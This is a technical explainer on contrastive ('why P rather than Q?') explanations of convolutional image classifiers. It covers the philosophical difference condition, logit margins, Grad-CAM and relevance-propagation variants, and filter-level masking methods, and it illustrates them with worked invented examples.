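# Contrastive explanations of convolutional network classifications and how far they depend on internal access

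## What it means to ask why a network chose one class rather than another

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "spoonbill", "flamingo" or "fox". The standard design has long been the convolutional neural network, which learns its pattern detectors from labelled examples rather than having a programmer write them. A contrastive explanation of a classification answers the question "why P rather than Q?", where P is the chosen class and Q is a rival that somebody had in mind, by giving the evidence that separates the two. In *SCOUT*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2020) give the example of a doctor who suspected lesion B and would naturally ask this question when a diagnostic system returned "lesion A". Some methods of answering it require the network's internal numbers, while others use only its outputs.

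### From photograph to label

A network receives a photograph of a roseate spoonbill, a pink wading bird with a flat, spoon-shaped bill, as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer slides a set of small filters, each a block of weights, over this grid. At each position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch matches the filter's pattern. Most networks then replace negative results with zero. The grid of responses is the filter's feature map.

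Filters in the next layer run over these feature maps instead of over pixels, so they respond to combinations of patterns, and each later layer does the same with the maps from the layer before it. Early filters tend to pick up edges and patches of colour. By the last convolutional layer, some filters respond to features a person could name. In *Towards Counterfactual and Contrastive Explainability and Transparency of DCNN Image Classifiers*, Tariq, Zia and Ghafoor (2025) examined VGG-16, a common network, on bird photographs. One top-layer filter responded most strongly to the red eye of the bronzed cowbird, and another to the bluish tinge on its wings. Many other filters respond to mixtures that have no name.

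The network now has a few hundred or a few thousand feature maps, and many designs average each one over all its positions. This pooling leaves one number per filter and throws away where in the picture the response occurred. A final linear layer turns the pooled numbers into one raw score, or logit, for each class:

$$z_k = \sum_c w_{k,c}\, g_c + b_k$$

Here $g_c$ is the average response of filter $c$, $w_{k,c}$ is the weight that class $k$ gives to that filter, and $b_k$ is a constant. The class with the highest logit wins. A last function, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. (Some networks, the original VGG-16 among them, have extra layers between the feature maps and the logits, which makes the route from filter to class less direct.)

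Dividing the probability of P by that of Q cancels the softmax denominator, and every other class drops out:

$$\log \frac{p_P}{p_Q} = z_P - z_Q = \sum_c (w_{P,c} - w_{Q,c})\, g_c + (b_P - b_Q)$$

This difference is the logit margin, which *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) takes as the quantity that a contrastive explanation should account for. A filter supports P over Q only to the extent that its weight for P exceeds its weight for Q. An invented network with three filters, three classes and no constants illustrates this. Each cell shows a filter's response multiplied by its weight for the class.

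| Filter and its average response | Spoonbill | Flamingo | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink plumage: 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × −1 = −3 |
| Flat bill: 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| S-shaped neck: 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 3 = 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| Logit | 10 | 6 | −3 |

Softmax gives the spoonbill about 98 per cent and the flamingo nearly all the rest. The answer to "why a spoonbill?" would start with the plumage, which supplies six of the spoonbill's ten points. The answer to "why a spoonbill rather than a flamingo?" should leave the plumage out, because it adds six points to both classes and the whole margin of four comes from the bill. Against the fox, the margin is thirteen points, nine of them from the plumage, so the answer is again much like the answer to the first question.

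### The difference condition

The idea that the answer depends on the alternative comes from the philosophy of explanation, where AI researchers most often cite Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). Events have too many causes to list, so Lipton proposes a rule for choosing which to cite, called the difference condition. To explain why P rather than Q, we cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. In a later essay, *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years. If other countries had the drought too, it cannot explain why the famine struck India rather than them, but the Indian government's failure to store food might.

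Dennis Temple had argued that "why P rather than Q?" means "why P and not Q?", so one could answer it by explaining P and then noting that P excludes Q. Lipton replies that any explanation of P would then explain why P happened rather than any incompatible alternative, which is false because what explains why Johnson beat Christie in a race may not explain why Johnson beat Williams. The same objection applies to using a single heat map for "spoonbill" to explain why a classifier chose that class over whatever rival the user names.

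David Lewis had a closer proposal, which was to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. For example, Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash had invited him. But suppose Oxford had invited him as well. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have caused him to go to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he went to Monash instead. Lipton's condition rules out this explanation because Oxford's invitation is a counterpart to Monash's.

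Lipton leaves open two difficulties that matter for networks. First, the difference condition works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare, such as two countries or two patients, but a classifier has only one photograph and a label it did not return. Second, real cases usually contain several differences, some with opposing effects, and there is no rule for combining them. In a network, hundreds of filters affect the result at once. The logit margin supplies a rule of sorts by adding up their effects, but adding them is a choice about what to count, and Lipton's account does not require it.

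Tim Miller brought this literature to AI in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its main finding was that people's explanations are contrastive, even when the alternative is unstated. Miller's running example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. To explain why a picture shows a spider rather than a beetle, the program can just say that the animal has eight legs rather than six, without mentioning eyes, wings or stingers. Keeping the explanation this short depends on choosing a sensible alternative. Lipton required that the two cases share a "largely similar history, against which the differences stand out". A spoonbill shares such a history with a flamingo, but little of it with a fox.

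Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, turned the difference condition into a formal definition that also works when there is no second case. A contrastive cause is a pair of values for the same variable or variables. The first is the actual value, which helps to produce P. The second is a different value that would help to produce Q in some situation that the model allows. If the label is "bee" rather than "fly", the two pairs are a stinger versus no stinger and four wings versus two. Having six legs also helps to cause the label "bee", but it is not part of a contrastive cause because flies have six legs too. Miller treats separately the question of why one real picture was labelled a bee and another a fly, which involves no hypothetical case.

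The spoonbill example comes from *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020). For "why spoonbill?" the heat map highlights the colour and shape of the body. For "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" it highlights the neck, because a flamingo has a long S-shaped neck and a spoonbill does not. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) adds "why spoonbill, rather than fox?", for which the heat map highlights all the bird's body parts. They present these as toy examples, so the pictures illustrate a good answer but are weak evidence that networks generally produce one.

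The neck also shows that the simple arithmetic misses absent features. In the invented network, the neck filter does not respond and so contributes nothing to the margin, although a person would readily cite the missing curve. Miller's pairs can include it, by contrasting a neck without the curve with one that has it. A method that counts only the responses that are present cannot, and needs another way to treat an absence as evidence.

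### Evidence and change

A related kind of explanation, the counterfactual, states what would have to be different for the network to return Q. In the invented network, the contrastive evidence against the flamingo is the flat bill, but the smallest change to any one filter that makes the flamingo win is to the neck response. Raising that response above 4/3 takes the flamingo's logit past ten, whereas erasing the bill entirely only makes the two birds' logits equal. So the evidence that separates two classes and the smallest change that switches the classification from one to the other can lie in different parts of the same picture.

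According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, contrastive and counterfactual explanations are confused because both involve something that did not happen. In a contrastive explanation it is an outcome (the label "flamingo"), and in a counterfactual one it is a cause (a curved neck). *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, makes the same distinction, but many technical papers do not. Wang and Vasconcelos use the two terms as synonyms. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues follow a tradition in formal logic where a "contrastive explanation" is a minimal set of features whose change alters the prediction, which is in effect a counterfactual. In *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025), contrastive explanations include both features to alter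 and features the rival class lacks. Tariq and colleagues at one point describe contrastive explanations as the features critical to the chosen class, without mentioning a rival class, although their own method does name one.

Miller judged in 2021 that most papers answering "why not?" questions offered counterfactual solutions and did not explicitly use the difference between the two outcomes. A method's name therefore does not reliably show whether it returns evidence for one class over the other or a change to the input that would switch the class.

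### Named and open rivals

The question "why did the network choose spoonbill rather than flamingo?" names a specific alternative. "Why spoonbill?" is often taken to mean "why spoonbill rather than anything else?", which leaves the alternative open. Lipton objected to the open form because explaining why P rather than not-P amounts to giving all the causes of P, which loses the brevity that made contrastive explanation attractive.

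In a classifier the open question at least has an exact form, because the list of alternatives is finite. The odds of P against all other classes together are

$$\log \frac{p_P}{1 - p_P} = z_P - \log \sum_{j \neq P} e^{z_j}$$

The strongest rival dominates the sum because the terms are exponentials. In the invented network, the fox adds almost nothing, so the open margin is 4.0 to one decimal place, the same as the margin over the flamingo alone. The open question is therefore in effect about the runner-up when there is a clear one, even though it doesn't name that class. If a dozen classes are nearly tied, it becomes an average over all of them and may not match any question a person would ask.

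Someone or something still has to choose the rival class, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls this choice non-trivial even when people explain things to each other. For example, Elmo's thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. For a classifier, the user can name the rival, or a program can default to the class with the second-highest score. That default suits someone checking why two classes get confused, but it may not be the class a particular user expected. Canizales and colleagues leave the rival open, since their definition accepts a change to any other label.

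### What the questioner can see

How well these questions can be answered depends on the level of access to the network. With label-only access, a person submits the photograph and gets back "spoonbill". That reveals nothing about flamingos, so the person can only alter the picture and record when the label changes. With score access, the network returns a probability for every class. The logarithm of $p_P/p_Q$ is exactly the logit margin, though the separate logits stay hidden because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. A person with scores can therefore cover the bill, resubmit the picture and measure how much of the margin over the flamingo has gone. If a service returns only its top few classes, however, the rival class may be missing from the list. Label-only and score access are both forms of query-only access.

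The most limited form of internal access is access to gradients, which measure how fast the margin changes as each pixel is changed slightly. One backward pass computes them for all pixels, whereas someone with only the scores would have to estimate them from many altered copies of the image. Computing gradients requires the weights, so people who have access to one usually have access to both, but a service could in principle return gradients and keep its weights secret. The fullest access includes activations and weights, which let a researcher split the margin filter by filter, as in the table, and switch a filter off to see the effect.

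Part of the literature uses "black box" for the lower steps of this ladder. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) defines a black box as a model that one can only query, without access to its architecture or weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) likewise restricts the term to the analysis of inputs and outputs, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts black-box methods with white-box methods that examine mechanisms.

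Elsewhere, "black box" means "opaque". Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, apply it to systems whose internal logic is hidden from the user. Tariq and colleagues call convolutional networks black boxes because people do not understand their workings well, but then read individual filters. Visser and colleagues also write of black-box methods, but take their concepts from a network's penultimate layer. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) covers both senses by defining a black box as having internals that are unknown, or known but beyond human understanding. A method described as explaining a black box may therefore need access to every weight in it, so "query-only" is the safer term for methods that do not need the weights.

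Approaches to contrastive explanation differ first in whether they need access to the network's internals. Gradient and relevance methods use that access to subtract the evidence for the rival class, and filter and concept methods use it to find the units that separate the two classes. Methods that hide parts of the image can work from queries alone, as can those that estimate gradients from outputs or train a copy of the model. Some methods that alter the image until the label changes need internal access, and others don't. These methods return a change to the image, while most of the others point to evidence already in it.

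## Subtracting the evidence for the rival class: gradients and relevance

The network computes the logit margin between P and Q from the photograph through a known sequence of multiplications, additions and cut-offs at zero. Someone with internal access can work back through that sequence and credit each part of the picture with a share of the margin. Existing software can do this because training uses the same backward pass to find how each weight affects the error. A contrastive explanation takes one pass, with only the starting signal changed and the photograph left unaltered. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) measured about 50 milliseconds for a contrastive map, against 1,160 for Score-CAM, which reruns the network on hundreds of masked copies of the picture.

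### Why one logit is not enough

Most methods of this kind start from the logit of P alone. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, use a linear classifier to show a problem with this. Adding the same amount to a feature's weight for every class shifts all the logits equally, so the softmax probabilities stay the same, but the feature's attribution changes. In the invented spoonbill network, the bill filter's response is 2, so adding 5 to all three weights for the flat bill raises every logit by 10. The bill now supplies 14 of the spoonbill's 20 points instead of 4 of 10, and overtakes the plumage, which still supplies 6. The margin over the flamingo is still four points, all from the bill, so the contrastive explanation stays the same.

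Lerma and Lucas (2023) made an equivalent change to a real network, VGG19, in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. The logit-based maps changed, while the probabilities and the maps based on them stayed the same. In a companion paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), they warn that two ordinary training runs could also produce the same probabilities but very different logit gradients.

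This is less likely than it sounds, at least in the last layer. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. Lerma and Lucas derive that the gradient of this loss with respect to a class's logit is the class's probability, minus one for the correct class. These gradients sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves a filter's average weight across classes at its small random starting value, so the single-logit maps of an untampered network are not arbitrary.

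Their more common defect is that they include evidence two classes share. In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) give the example of the blue grosbeak, a songbird that differs from the grandala mainly in wing colour. The classifier's weights for the two species are similar, and the blue body raises both logits. The two maps are therefore almost identical, and both concentrate on the body.

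### Two ways of passing credit backwards

Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, assigns credit to regions of a convolutional layer, usually the last. It computes the gradient of a class's logit with respect to every position in every feature map, then averages these gradients over each map to get one weight per filter. It adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

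$$\alpha_{k,c} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial A^c_{ij}}, \qquad M_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \alpha_{k,c}\, A^c\Big)$$

Here $A^c$ is the feature map of filter $c$, and $Z$ is its number of positions. In a network that averages its feature maps and then applies one linear layer, the gradient is the same at every position, and $\alpha_{k,c}$ is the classifier weight $w_{k,c}$ divided by $Z$. The map then shows where in the picture each filter's contribution came from, and before the ReLU its values add up to the logit minus its constant term. The map is coarse, though. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, a 14-by-14 map has cells 16 pixels across, fine enough to pick out a bird's head but not the edge of its bill.

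Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, continues down to the pixels. It starts by placing the logit of P on P's output unit and zero on every other output. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. The most common rule counts only positive weights. Write $u_{ij} = x_i \max(w_{ij}, 0)$ for what unit $i$, with response $x_i$, contributed to unit $j$ through the weight $w_{ij}$. Unit $i$ then receives

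$$R_i = \sum_j R_j\,\frac{u_{ij}}{\sum_h u_{hj}}$$

If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit that holds 8 points of relevance, they receive 6 and 2. Where the network kept only the largest response in a small block (max pooling), all the relevance goes to the position that supplied that response. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance values of the pixels add up to the logit.

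The resulting maps depend very little on the class. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, computed them for the top three predictions of three well-known networks, and then for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. The four maps for each picture were almost identical. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the map showed both animals whichever one they chose to explain. They argue that relevance can reach only the units that were active and the positions selected by the pooling. The photograph determines both, so changing the class changes the amounts of relevance but hardly affects the pattern.

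### Subtracting all the other classes

To remove the common pattern, Gu and colleagues construct an opposite of the class being explained, such as "non-zebra" for zebra. They spread the zebra's logit evenly over all the other classes and propagate it down to the pixels. They then subtract the resulting map from the zebra's own map and keep only the positive values. Both maps have the same total, so they need no rescaling. A second version builds the opposite by reversing the signs of the zebra's last-layer weights. In the photographs with a zebra and an elephant, the new maps showed only the animal whose class was being explained.

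Gu and colleagues also covered the 9-by-9-pixel patch around each map's highest point and measured how far the score of the correct class fell. On AlexNet, an early convolutional network, the average fall was 0.162 with ordinary relevance maps and 0.209 with contrastive ones. On VGG-16 the gain was slight, from 0.371 to 0.384. Guided Backpropagation, which uses no rival class and gives much the same map for every class, reached 0.448 on VGG-16. The test therefore mostly measures whether a map finds the main object, since a method that barely distinguishes between classes can outscore contrastive maps. Gu and colleagues also concede that their maps for similar classes remain similar.

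One reason is that the subtraction is divided equally among the rival classes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, each rival receives 1/999 of it, whether it closely resembles P or is unrelated to the picture. In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) use a small invented network to show that equal penalties can even cancel the relevance of the most important unit and assign the credit to the wrong pixel. They start instead from the gradient of the softmax function. P receives $p_P(1-p_P)$ and every other class $s$ receives $-p_P\,p_s$, so the amount subtracted for each rival is proportional to the probability the network assigns it. For a photograph labelled "spider web", the map for that label leaves out almost all of the spider.

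Iwana and colleagues repeated the patch test on 50,000 images with VGG-16. For the correct class, covering the highest point of their maps lowered the probability more than it did with either earlier relevance method, at every patch size. They then tested the second most probable class, which is often a lesser object in the scene. Their maps did best again, while covering the highest point of an ordinary relevance map made that class more probable, presumably because the point lay on the main object. This second test is better evidence that the maps separate classes than the test on the correct class. The method did poorly when the target filled the whole picture or was only a minor part of it, such as chocolate sauce on a dessert.

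Wang and Wang object that this use of the softmax gradient lacks a sufficient justification. One gap is that the resulting maps can rank regions but do not divide the margin between any two logits among the pixels. The starting values sum to zero, both here and in the even spread, and propagation preserves totals. Before the negative values are dropped, the pixel relevances must therefore also sum to zero rather than to the margin.

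### A loss with the rival as its label

Prabhushankar and colleagues choose a specific rival class and introduce it through the training loss. They take a photograph that the network has classified as P (say, a spoonbill) and compute the cross-entropy loss as if the correct label were Q (say, a flamingo). The backward pass then gives the changes that training would make if the photograph were labelled Q. They stop the pass at the last convolutional layer and use the averaged gradients as the filter weights in Grad-CAM.

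The loss and its gradient with respect to each logit are

$$L_Q = -\log p_Q = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_Q, \qquad \frac{\partial L_Q}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=Q]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=Q]$ is one for the rival class and zero for the others. Let $a_k$ stand for the ordinary Grad-CAM map of class $k$ before the ReLU. The contrastive map, also before the ReLU, is then

$$\sum_k p_k\, a_k - a_Q = \sum_k p_k\,(a_k - a_Q)$$

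The two sides are equal because the probabilities sum to one. If the network gives P a probability close to one, the other terms are negligible and the map is the contrast $a_P - a_Q$. At lower probabilities of P, the map also includes the contrast between Q and every other class that has an appreciable probability. The map therefore shows the evidence against Q, which may favour P or another class.

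One of the method's standard examples, a photograph of a bull mastiff and a cat, shows the difference. For "why bull mastiff, rather than boxer?", AlRegib and Prabhushankar report that the map highlights the dog's heavy jowls and also the cat. The cat makes "boxer" less probable, and the formula includes it whenever a cat class has an appreciable share of the probability, even though the cat is no reason to prefer one breed of dog to another. When Prabhushankar and colleagues set Q equal to P, the map highlighted the cat again. This also fits the formula, because only the terms for classes that compete with P remain.

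A more direct way to specify the rival class is to start the backward pass from the difference between the two logits. Zhang and colleagues use $z_P - \gamma z_Q$, where $\gamma$ sets how much of the rival to subtract. A value of zero gives ordinary Grad-CAM and a value of one gives the pure contrast. Their default sets $\gamma$ to 0.6 and averages over the three most similar classes. With this default, 40 per cent of any amount added equally to all the classes stays in the map, whereas the pure contrast would remove it.

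The result also depends on whether the subtraction comes before or after the ReLU. Suppose a beak contributes 1.0 to the logit of P and −0.5 to that of Q, a contrast of 1.5. In the finished maps, the ReLU has already turned −0.5 into zero, so subtracting one map from the other gives only 1.0 and loses the evidence against Q. Zhang and colleagues subtract before the ReLU and find that subtracting finished maps gives noisy results.

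Their measured gains are modest. On a set of 525 bird species, they covered the top 5 per cent of pixels and recorded how much further the probability of P fell than that of its closest rival. The difference was 0.174 for Grad-CAM and 0.192 for the contrastive version. The usual deletion measure, which tracks only P, was nearly the same for both methods (0.079 against 0.076, where lower is better).

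### Mean, max and weighted contrast

If nobody has named a rival, there are three common ways to combine the other classes. For a feature with attribution $a_k$ towards each class $k$, and $C$ classes in all, they are:

$$\text{mean:}\quad a_P - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{s\neq P} a_s$$

$$\text{max:}\quad a_P - a_{s^*}, \quad \text{where } s^* \text{ is the runner-up}$$

$$\text{weighted:}\quad a_P - \sum_{s\neq P}\frac{p_s}{1-p_P}\,a_s$$

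The weights in the last formula sum to one. They are the probabilities the network would give to the other classes if P were not on the list.

In this invented example, a network with three classes gives a photograph of a bird the logits 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0. The first three columns of numbers show how much each part of the photograph contributes to each logit, and the remaining columns compare the contrasts for class 1.

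| Part of the picture | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Mean | Max | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Beak | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.46 |
| Background | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.90 | −1.00 | −0.98 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

For class 1 alone, the body ranks first by a wide margin. Softmax gives the three classes probabilities of 0.604, 0.366 and 0.030, so class 2 gets a weight of 0.366/0.396, or 0.924, and class 3 gets 0.076. The weighted contrast is 3.0 − (0.924 × 3.0 + 0.076 × 0.2), or about 0.21, for the body and 1.0 − (0.924 × −0.5 + 0.076 × 0), or about 1.46, for the beak. The beak now ranks first because it is evidence against class 2 as well as for class 1. Under mean contrast the body still ranks first, because class 3 gets the same weight as class 2 despite its probability of only 0.030.

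With more classes, mean contrast hardly changes the map. Wang and Wang found that it gave almost the same maps as plain Grad-CAM on photographs of 200 bird species, which they attribute to positive and negative attributions cancelling out in the average. The training argument above supports this result. If a filter's weights average roughly zero across the classes, subtracting the mean of the others just multiplies the map by $C/(C-1)$. Piland and colleagues also find that the mean version reproduces Grad-CAM, but they consider this an advantage because they want a replacement that looks the same on ordinary networks and is harder to tamper with. They add that when there are many classes with widely spread logits, the mean is steadier than a baseline dominated by one strong rival, though that steadiness is a drawback for separating two similar birds.

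Max contrast has the opposite problem. Wang and Wang point out that it ignores every class ranked below second, and that its maps for the top two classes are exact negatives of each other. In one photograph, a bird's head supported both the network's first choice, the groove-billed ani, and its third, the shiny cowbird. Weighted contrast showed that the head favoured the cowbird more, which max contrast missed. The objection is fair if the question is "why P rather than anything else?". But if the question is "why P rather than the runner-up, Q?", the two maps should be negatives of each other, because whatever favours P over Q counts equally against Q over P.

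### The gradient of a probability

Weighted contrast seems to require a separate map for every class. It does not, because the gradient of P's probability already contains it. Differentiating softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial p_P}{\partial z_k} = p_P\,(\mathbf{1}[k=P] - p_k)$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of $p_P$ with respect to the pixels, or to any layer in between, is

$$\nabla p_P = p_P\Big[(1-p_P)\nabla z_P - \sum_{s\neq P} p_s \nabla z_s\Big] = p_P(1-p_P)\Big[\nabla z_P - \sum_{s\neq P}\frac{p_s}{1-p_P}\nabla z_s\Big]$$

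The last bracket is the weighted contrast of the logit gradients. The same relation holds for any attribution that is linear in the gradient. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) proves it for one such attribution, Grad-CAM before its ReLU. Switching from the logit to the probability therefore turns a single-class explanation into a contrastive one without extra computation. In Cai's example, a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the logit-based map for "tiger cat" wrongly highlights the dog as well, while the probability-based map does not.

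In the invented example the factor $p_P(1-p_P)$ is 0.24, which shrinks all the values equally and so doesn't change their ranking. As $p_P$ approaches 1, the factor approaches zero, and so do the map's values. Cai reports a photograph of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, that the network ResNet-18 classified with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The logit-based map highlighted the animal, but the probability-based map did not. Software rescales a map before displaying it, so the small factor would be harmless in exact arithmetic. But in the usual 32-bit format such a probability rounds to 1, so $1-p_P$ comes out as zero.

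Not all the ways around this keep the contrast. Lerma and Lucas advise going back to logits for methods such as Grad-CAM that suffer from fading. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the factor $p_P$ but leaves $1-p_P$, which causes the fading. Cai adds the logit to the log-probability, which makes the map equal to $a_P$ plus the weighted contrast multiplied by $1-p_P$. In the invented example, this gives the body 3.08 and the beak 1.58, so the body ranks first again. As the network becomes more confident, the result approaches the plain logit map.

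The logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{p_P}{1-p_P}$, is a better starting point. Its gradient is exactly the weighted contrast, with no factor in front. It is also the open margin of P over all other classes, so a program can compute it from the logits without forming a probability that rounds to 1. The log-sum-exp baseline in Piland and colleagues has the same gradient.

Wang and Wang tested the contrasts on nine convolutional networks and 50,000 ImageNet photographs, moving every pixel by at most a thousandth in the direction given by the sign of each gradient. Weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the network's accuracy more than the plain logit gradient, the mean contrast or the max contrast did. Raising the target's logit often did not raise its probability, which is a good argument against relying on one logit. The ranking of the methods is weaker evidence, because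 weighted contrast points in the direction that increases the probability fastest and so was almost certain to do best. Their blurring tests, which hide the regions that a map marks, are less circular.

Logits are still useful for some purposes. Wang and Wang themselves find that logit-based maps locate the object better, while probability-based maps separate the classes better. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), Grad-CAM and related methods did better when explaining probabilities, but methods that add up gradients along a path between two images did better with logits.

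### What the methods read

All these methods place a signal on the logits and propagate it backwards through the network, but they differ in which signal they use and how they propagate it.

| Method | Signal on the logits | What it reads inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 on P | One layer's feature maps and the gradients at that layer |
| Relevance propagation | $z_P$ on P | Weights and activations of all layers, and pooling winners |
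| Contrastive relevance propagation, Gu and colleagues | $z_P$ on P, $-z_P/(C-1)$ on each other class | Weights and activations of all layers, and pooling winners |
| Softmax-gradient variant, Iwana and colleagues | $p_P(1-p_P)$ on P, $-p_P\,p_s$ on each other class | Weights and activations of all layers, and pooling winners |
| Contrastive Grad-CAM, Prabhushankar and colleagues | $p_Q - 1$ on Q, $p_k$ on each other class | One layer's feature maps and the gradients at that layer |
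| Finer-CAM, Zhang and colleagues | 1 on P, $-\gamma$ on Q | One layer's feature maps and the gradients at that layer |
| Weighted contrast of pixel gradients, Wang and Wang | 1 on P, $-p_s/(1-p_P)$ on each other class | Gradients at the pixels only |

Relevance propagation depends most on the network's internals, because it needs a hand-written rule for each type of layer, and it can fail on an unfamiliar design. Gu and colleagues left GoogLeNet out of their measurements because the zeros padding the edges of its feature maps distorted the results. The Grad-CAM family needs only one layer's responses and gradients. In a network that ends in averaging and a single linear layer, the classifier weights can replace the gradients, so no backward pass is needed.

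Two networks that give the same probabilities for every possible image also have the same pixel gradients of $p_P$, however different their internals are. Internal access makes the gradient contrast exact and quick to compute, but score access is enough in principle to estimate it, because it depends only on the outputs. Score access is not enough for Grad-CAM or relevance maps, because two networks with the same outputs could have entirely different feature maps.

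The contrast enters all these methods at the top of the network because, as Wang and Wang observe, all classes share the layers below the final linear one, and only the final weights distinguish P from Q. In a network with one linear layer after the averaging, the pure contrast therefore consists of the same filter-by-filter products as the logit margin. A heat map sums these products at each position, so it can show that a bird's head favoured P, but not whether the filter responsible had detected the eye, the bill or the colour.

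## Locating the difference in the network's filters and concepts

A list of the filters that favoured P can show what a heat map leaves out. Tariq and colleagues, whose method appeared in the journal *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2022 and as a preprint in January 2025, argue that an explanation has to come from the level of the filters. In their view, someone who only alters the input and watches the output may get an account that does not match how the network reaches its classification. Searching for the pixels to change also takes a lot of computation, because there are so many combinations to try, and the pixels found may not form anything a person would recognise.

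The case for using filters and concepts is strongest for features that the photograph lacks. A heat map can only mark places in the picture it explains. On a photograph of a blackbird, it can mark the eye, but it cannot show the red eye that a cowbird would have. A researcher who finds the filter for red eyes can use photographs of cowbirds to show the feature it detects.

Examining a network's filters can also help explain its mistakes. In one test, VGG-16 labelled a red-winged blackbird as a myrtle warbler with 92 per cent probability. The Grad-CAM maps for the two species marked similar regions. SCOUT, a heat-map method that contrasts two named classes, marked the orange patch on the wing as evidence for the warbler, although that patch is typical of the blackbird. Among the filters that Tariq and colleagues' method selected, the most active, number 504, responded to the branches behind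 the bird. It also responded mainly to branches in photographs of myrtle warblers, which suggests that the network had learned to associate the species with branches. An engineer could retrain that filter or switch it off.

### Masking some filters and raising others

Tariq and colleagues replace VGG-16's last layers with averaging and a single linear layer, so each of the 512 filters in the top convolutional layer supplies one number, $g_c$, to the class scores. They leave this network unchanged and train two single-layer add-ons that each take the 512 numbers as input.

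One add-on selects the "minimum correct" filters, a small set that is enough to keep the prediction P. It outputs a mask $m$ with one value per filter:

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}_{0.5}\big(\sigma(Vg + v)\big), \qquad \hat{y} = h(m \circ g)$$

Here $V$ and $v$ are the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ squeezes each value into the range from zero to one. $\mathrm{ReLU}_{0.5}$ sets values below 0.5 to zero and leaves the others alone, so the mask is nearly binary during training. Tariq and colleagues round it to zeros and ones afterwards. The mask multiplies the filter responses one by one, and $h$, the network's own final layer and softmax, turns the result into new probabilities $\hat{y}$. The loss has three terms:

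$$L_{\text{correct}} = L_{CE}(\hat{y}, P) + \lambda \sum_c |m_c| - \sum_c |m_c\, g_c\, w_{P,c}|$$

The cross-entropy term $L_{CE}$ is low when the masked network still gives P a high probability. The middle term charges for every filter left on, and $\lambda$ sets the price. The last term rewards filters that contribute a lot to P's logit. (The published equations put two minus signs before this term, which would cancel and punish strong filters. The reported values fit a single minus sign.)

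The other add-on finds the "minimum incorrect" filters, whose responses would have had to be higher for the network to return Q. It outputs an addition $d_c$ for each filter, which the ReLU keeps from being negative:

$$d = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ug + u), \qquad \hat{y} = h(g + d), \qquad L_{\text{incorrect}} = L_{CE}(\hat{y}, Q) + \lambda \sum_c d_c$$

The cross-entropy term now pushes the prediction towards Q, while the other term keeps the additions few and small.

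In the invented spoonbill network, the losses favour different filters. With only the bill filter left on, the logits are 4, 0 and 0, which gives the spoonbill a probability of about 96 per cent. With only the plumage filter on, the spoonbill and the flamingo tie at 6. Cross-entropy and the penalty per filter therefore select the bill, which is also the contrastive evidence against the flamingo. But the reward for a large contribution to the spoonbill's logit favours the plumage, which adds 6 to that logit while the bill adds only 4. This reward can therefore bring back evidence that both birds share.

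The first loss does not include the rival class, Q. A blackbird's minimum correct filters are the same whether the user asks "why not a cowbird?" or "why not a warbler?", so they explain only why the network chose P. Q affects only the additions, which make up a counterfactual explanation.

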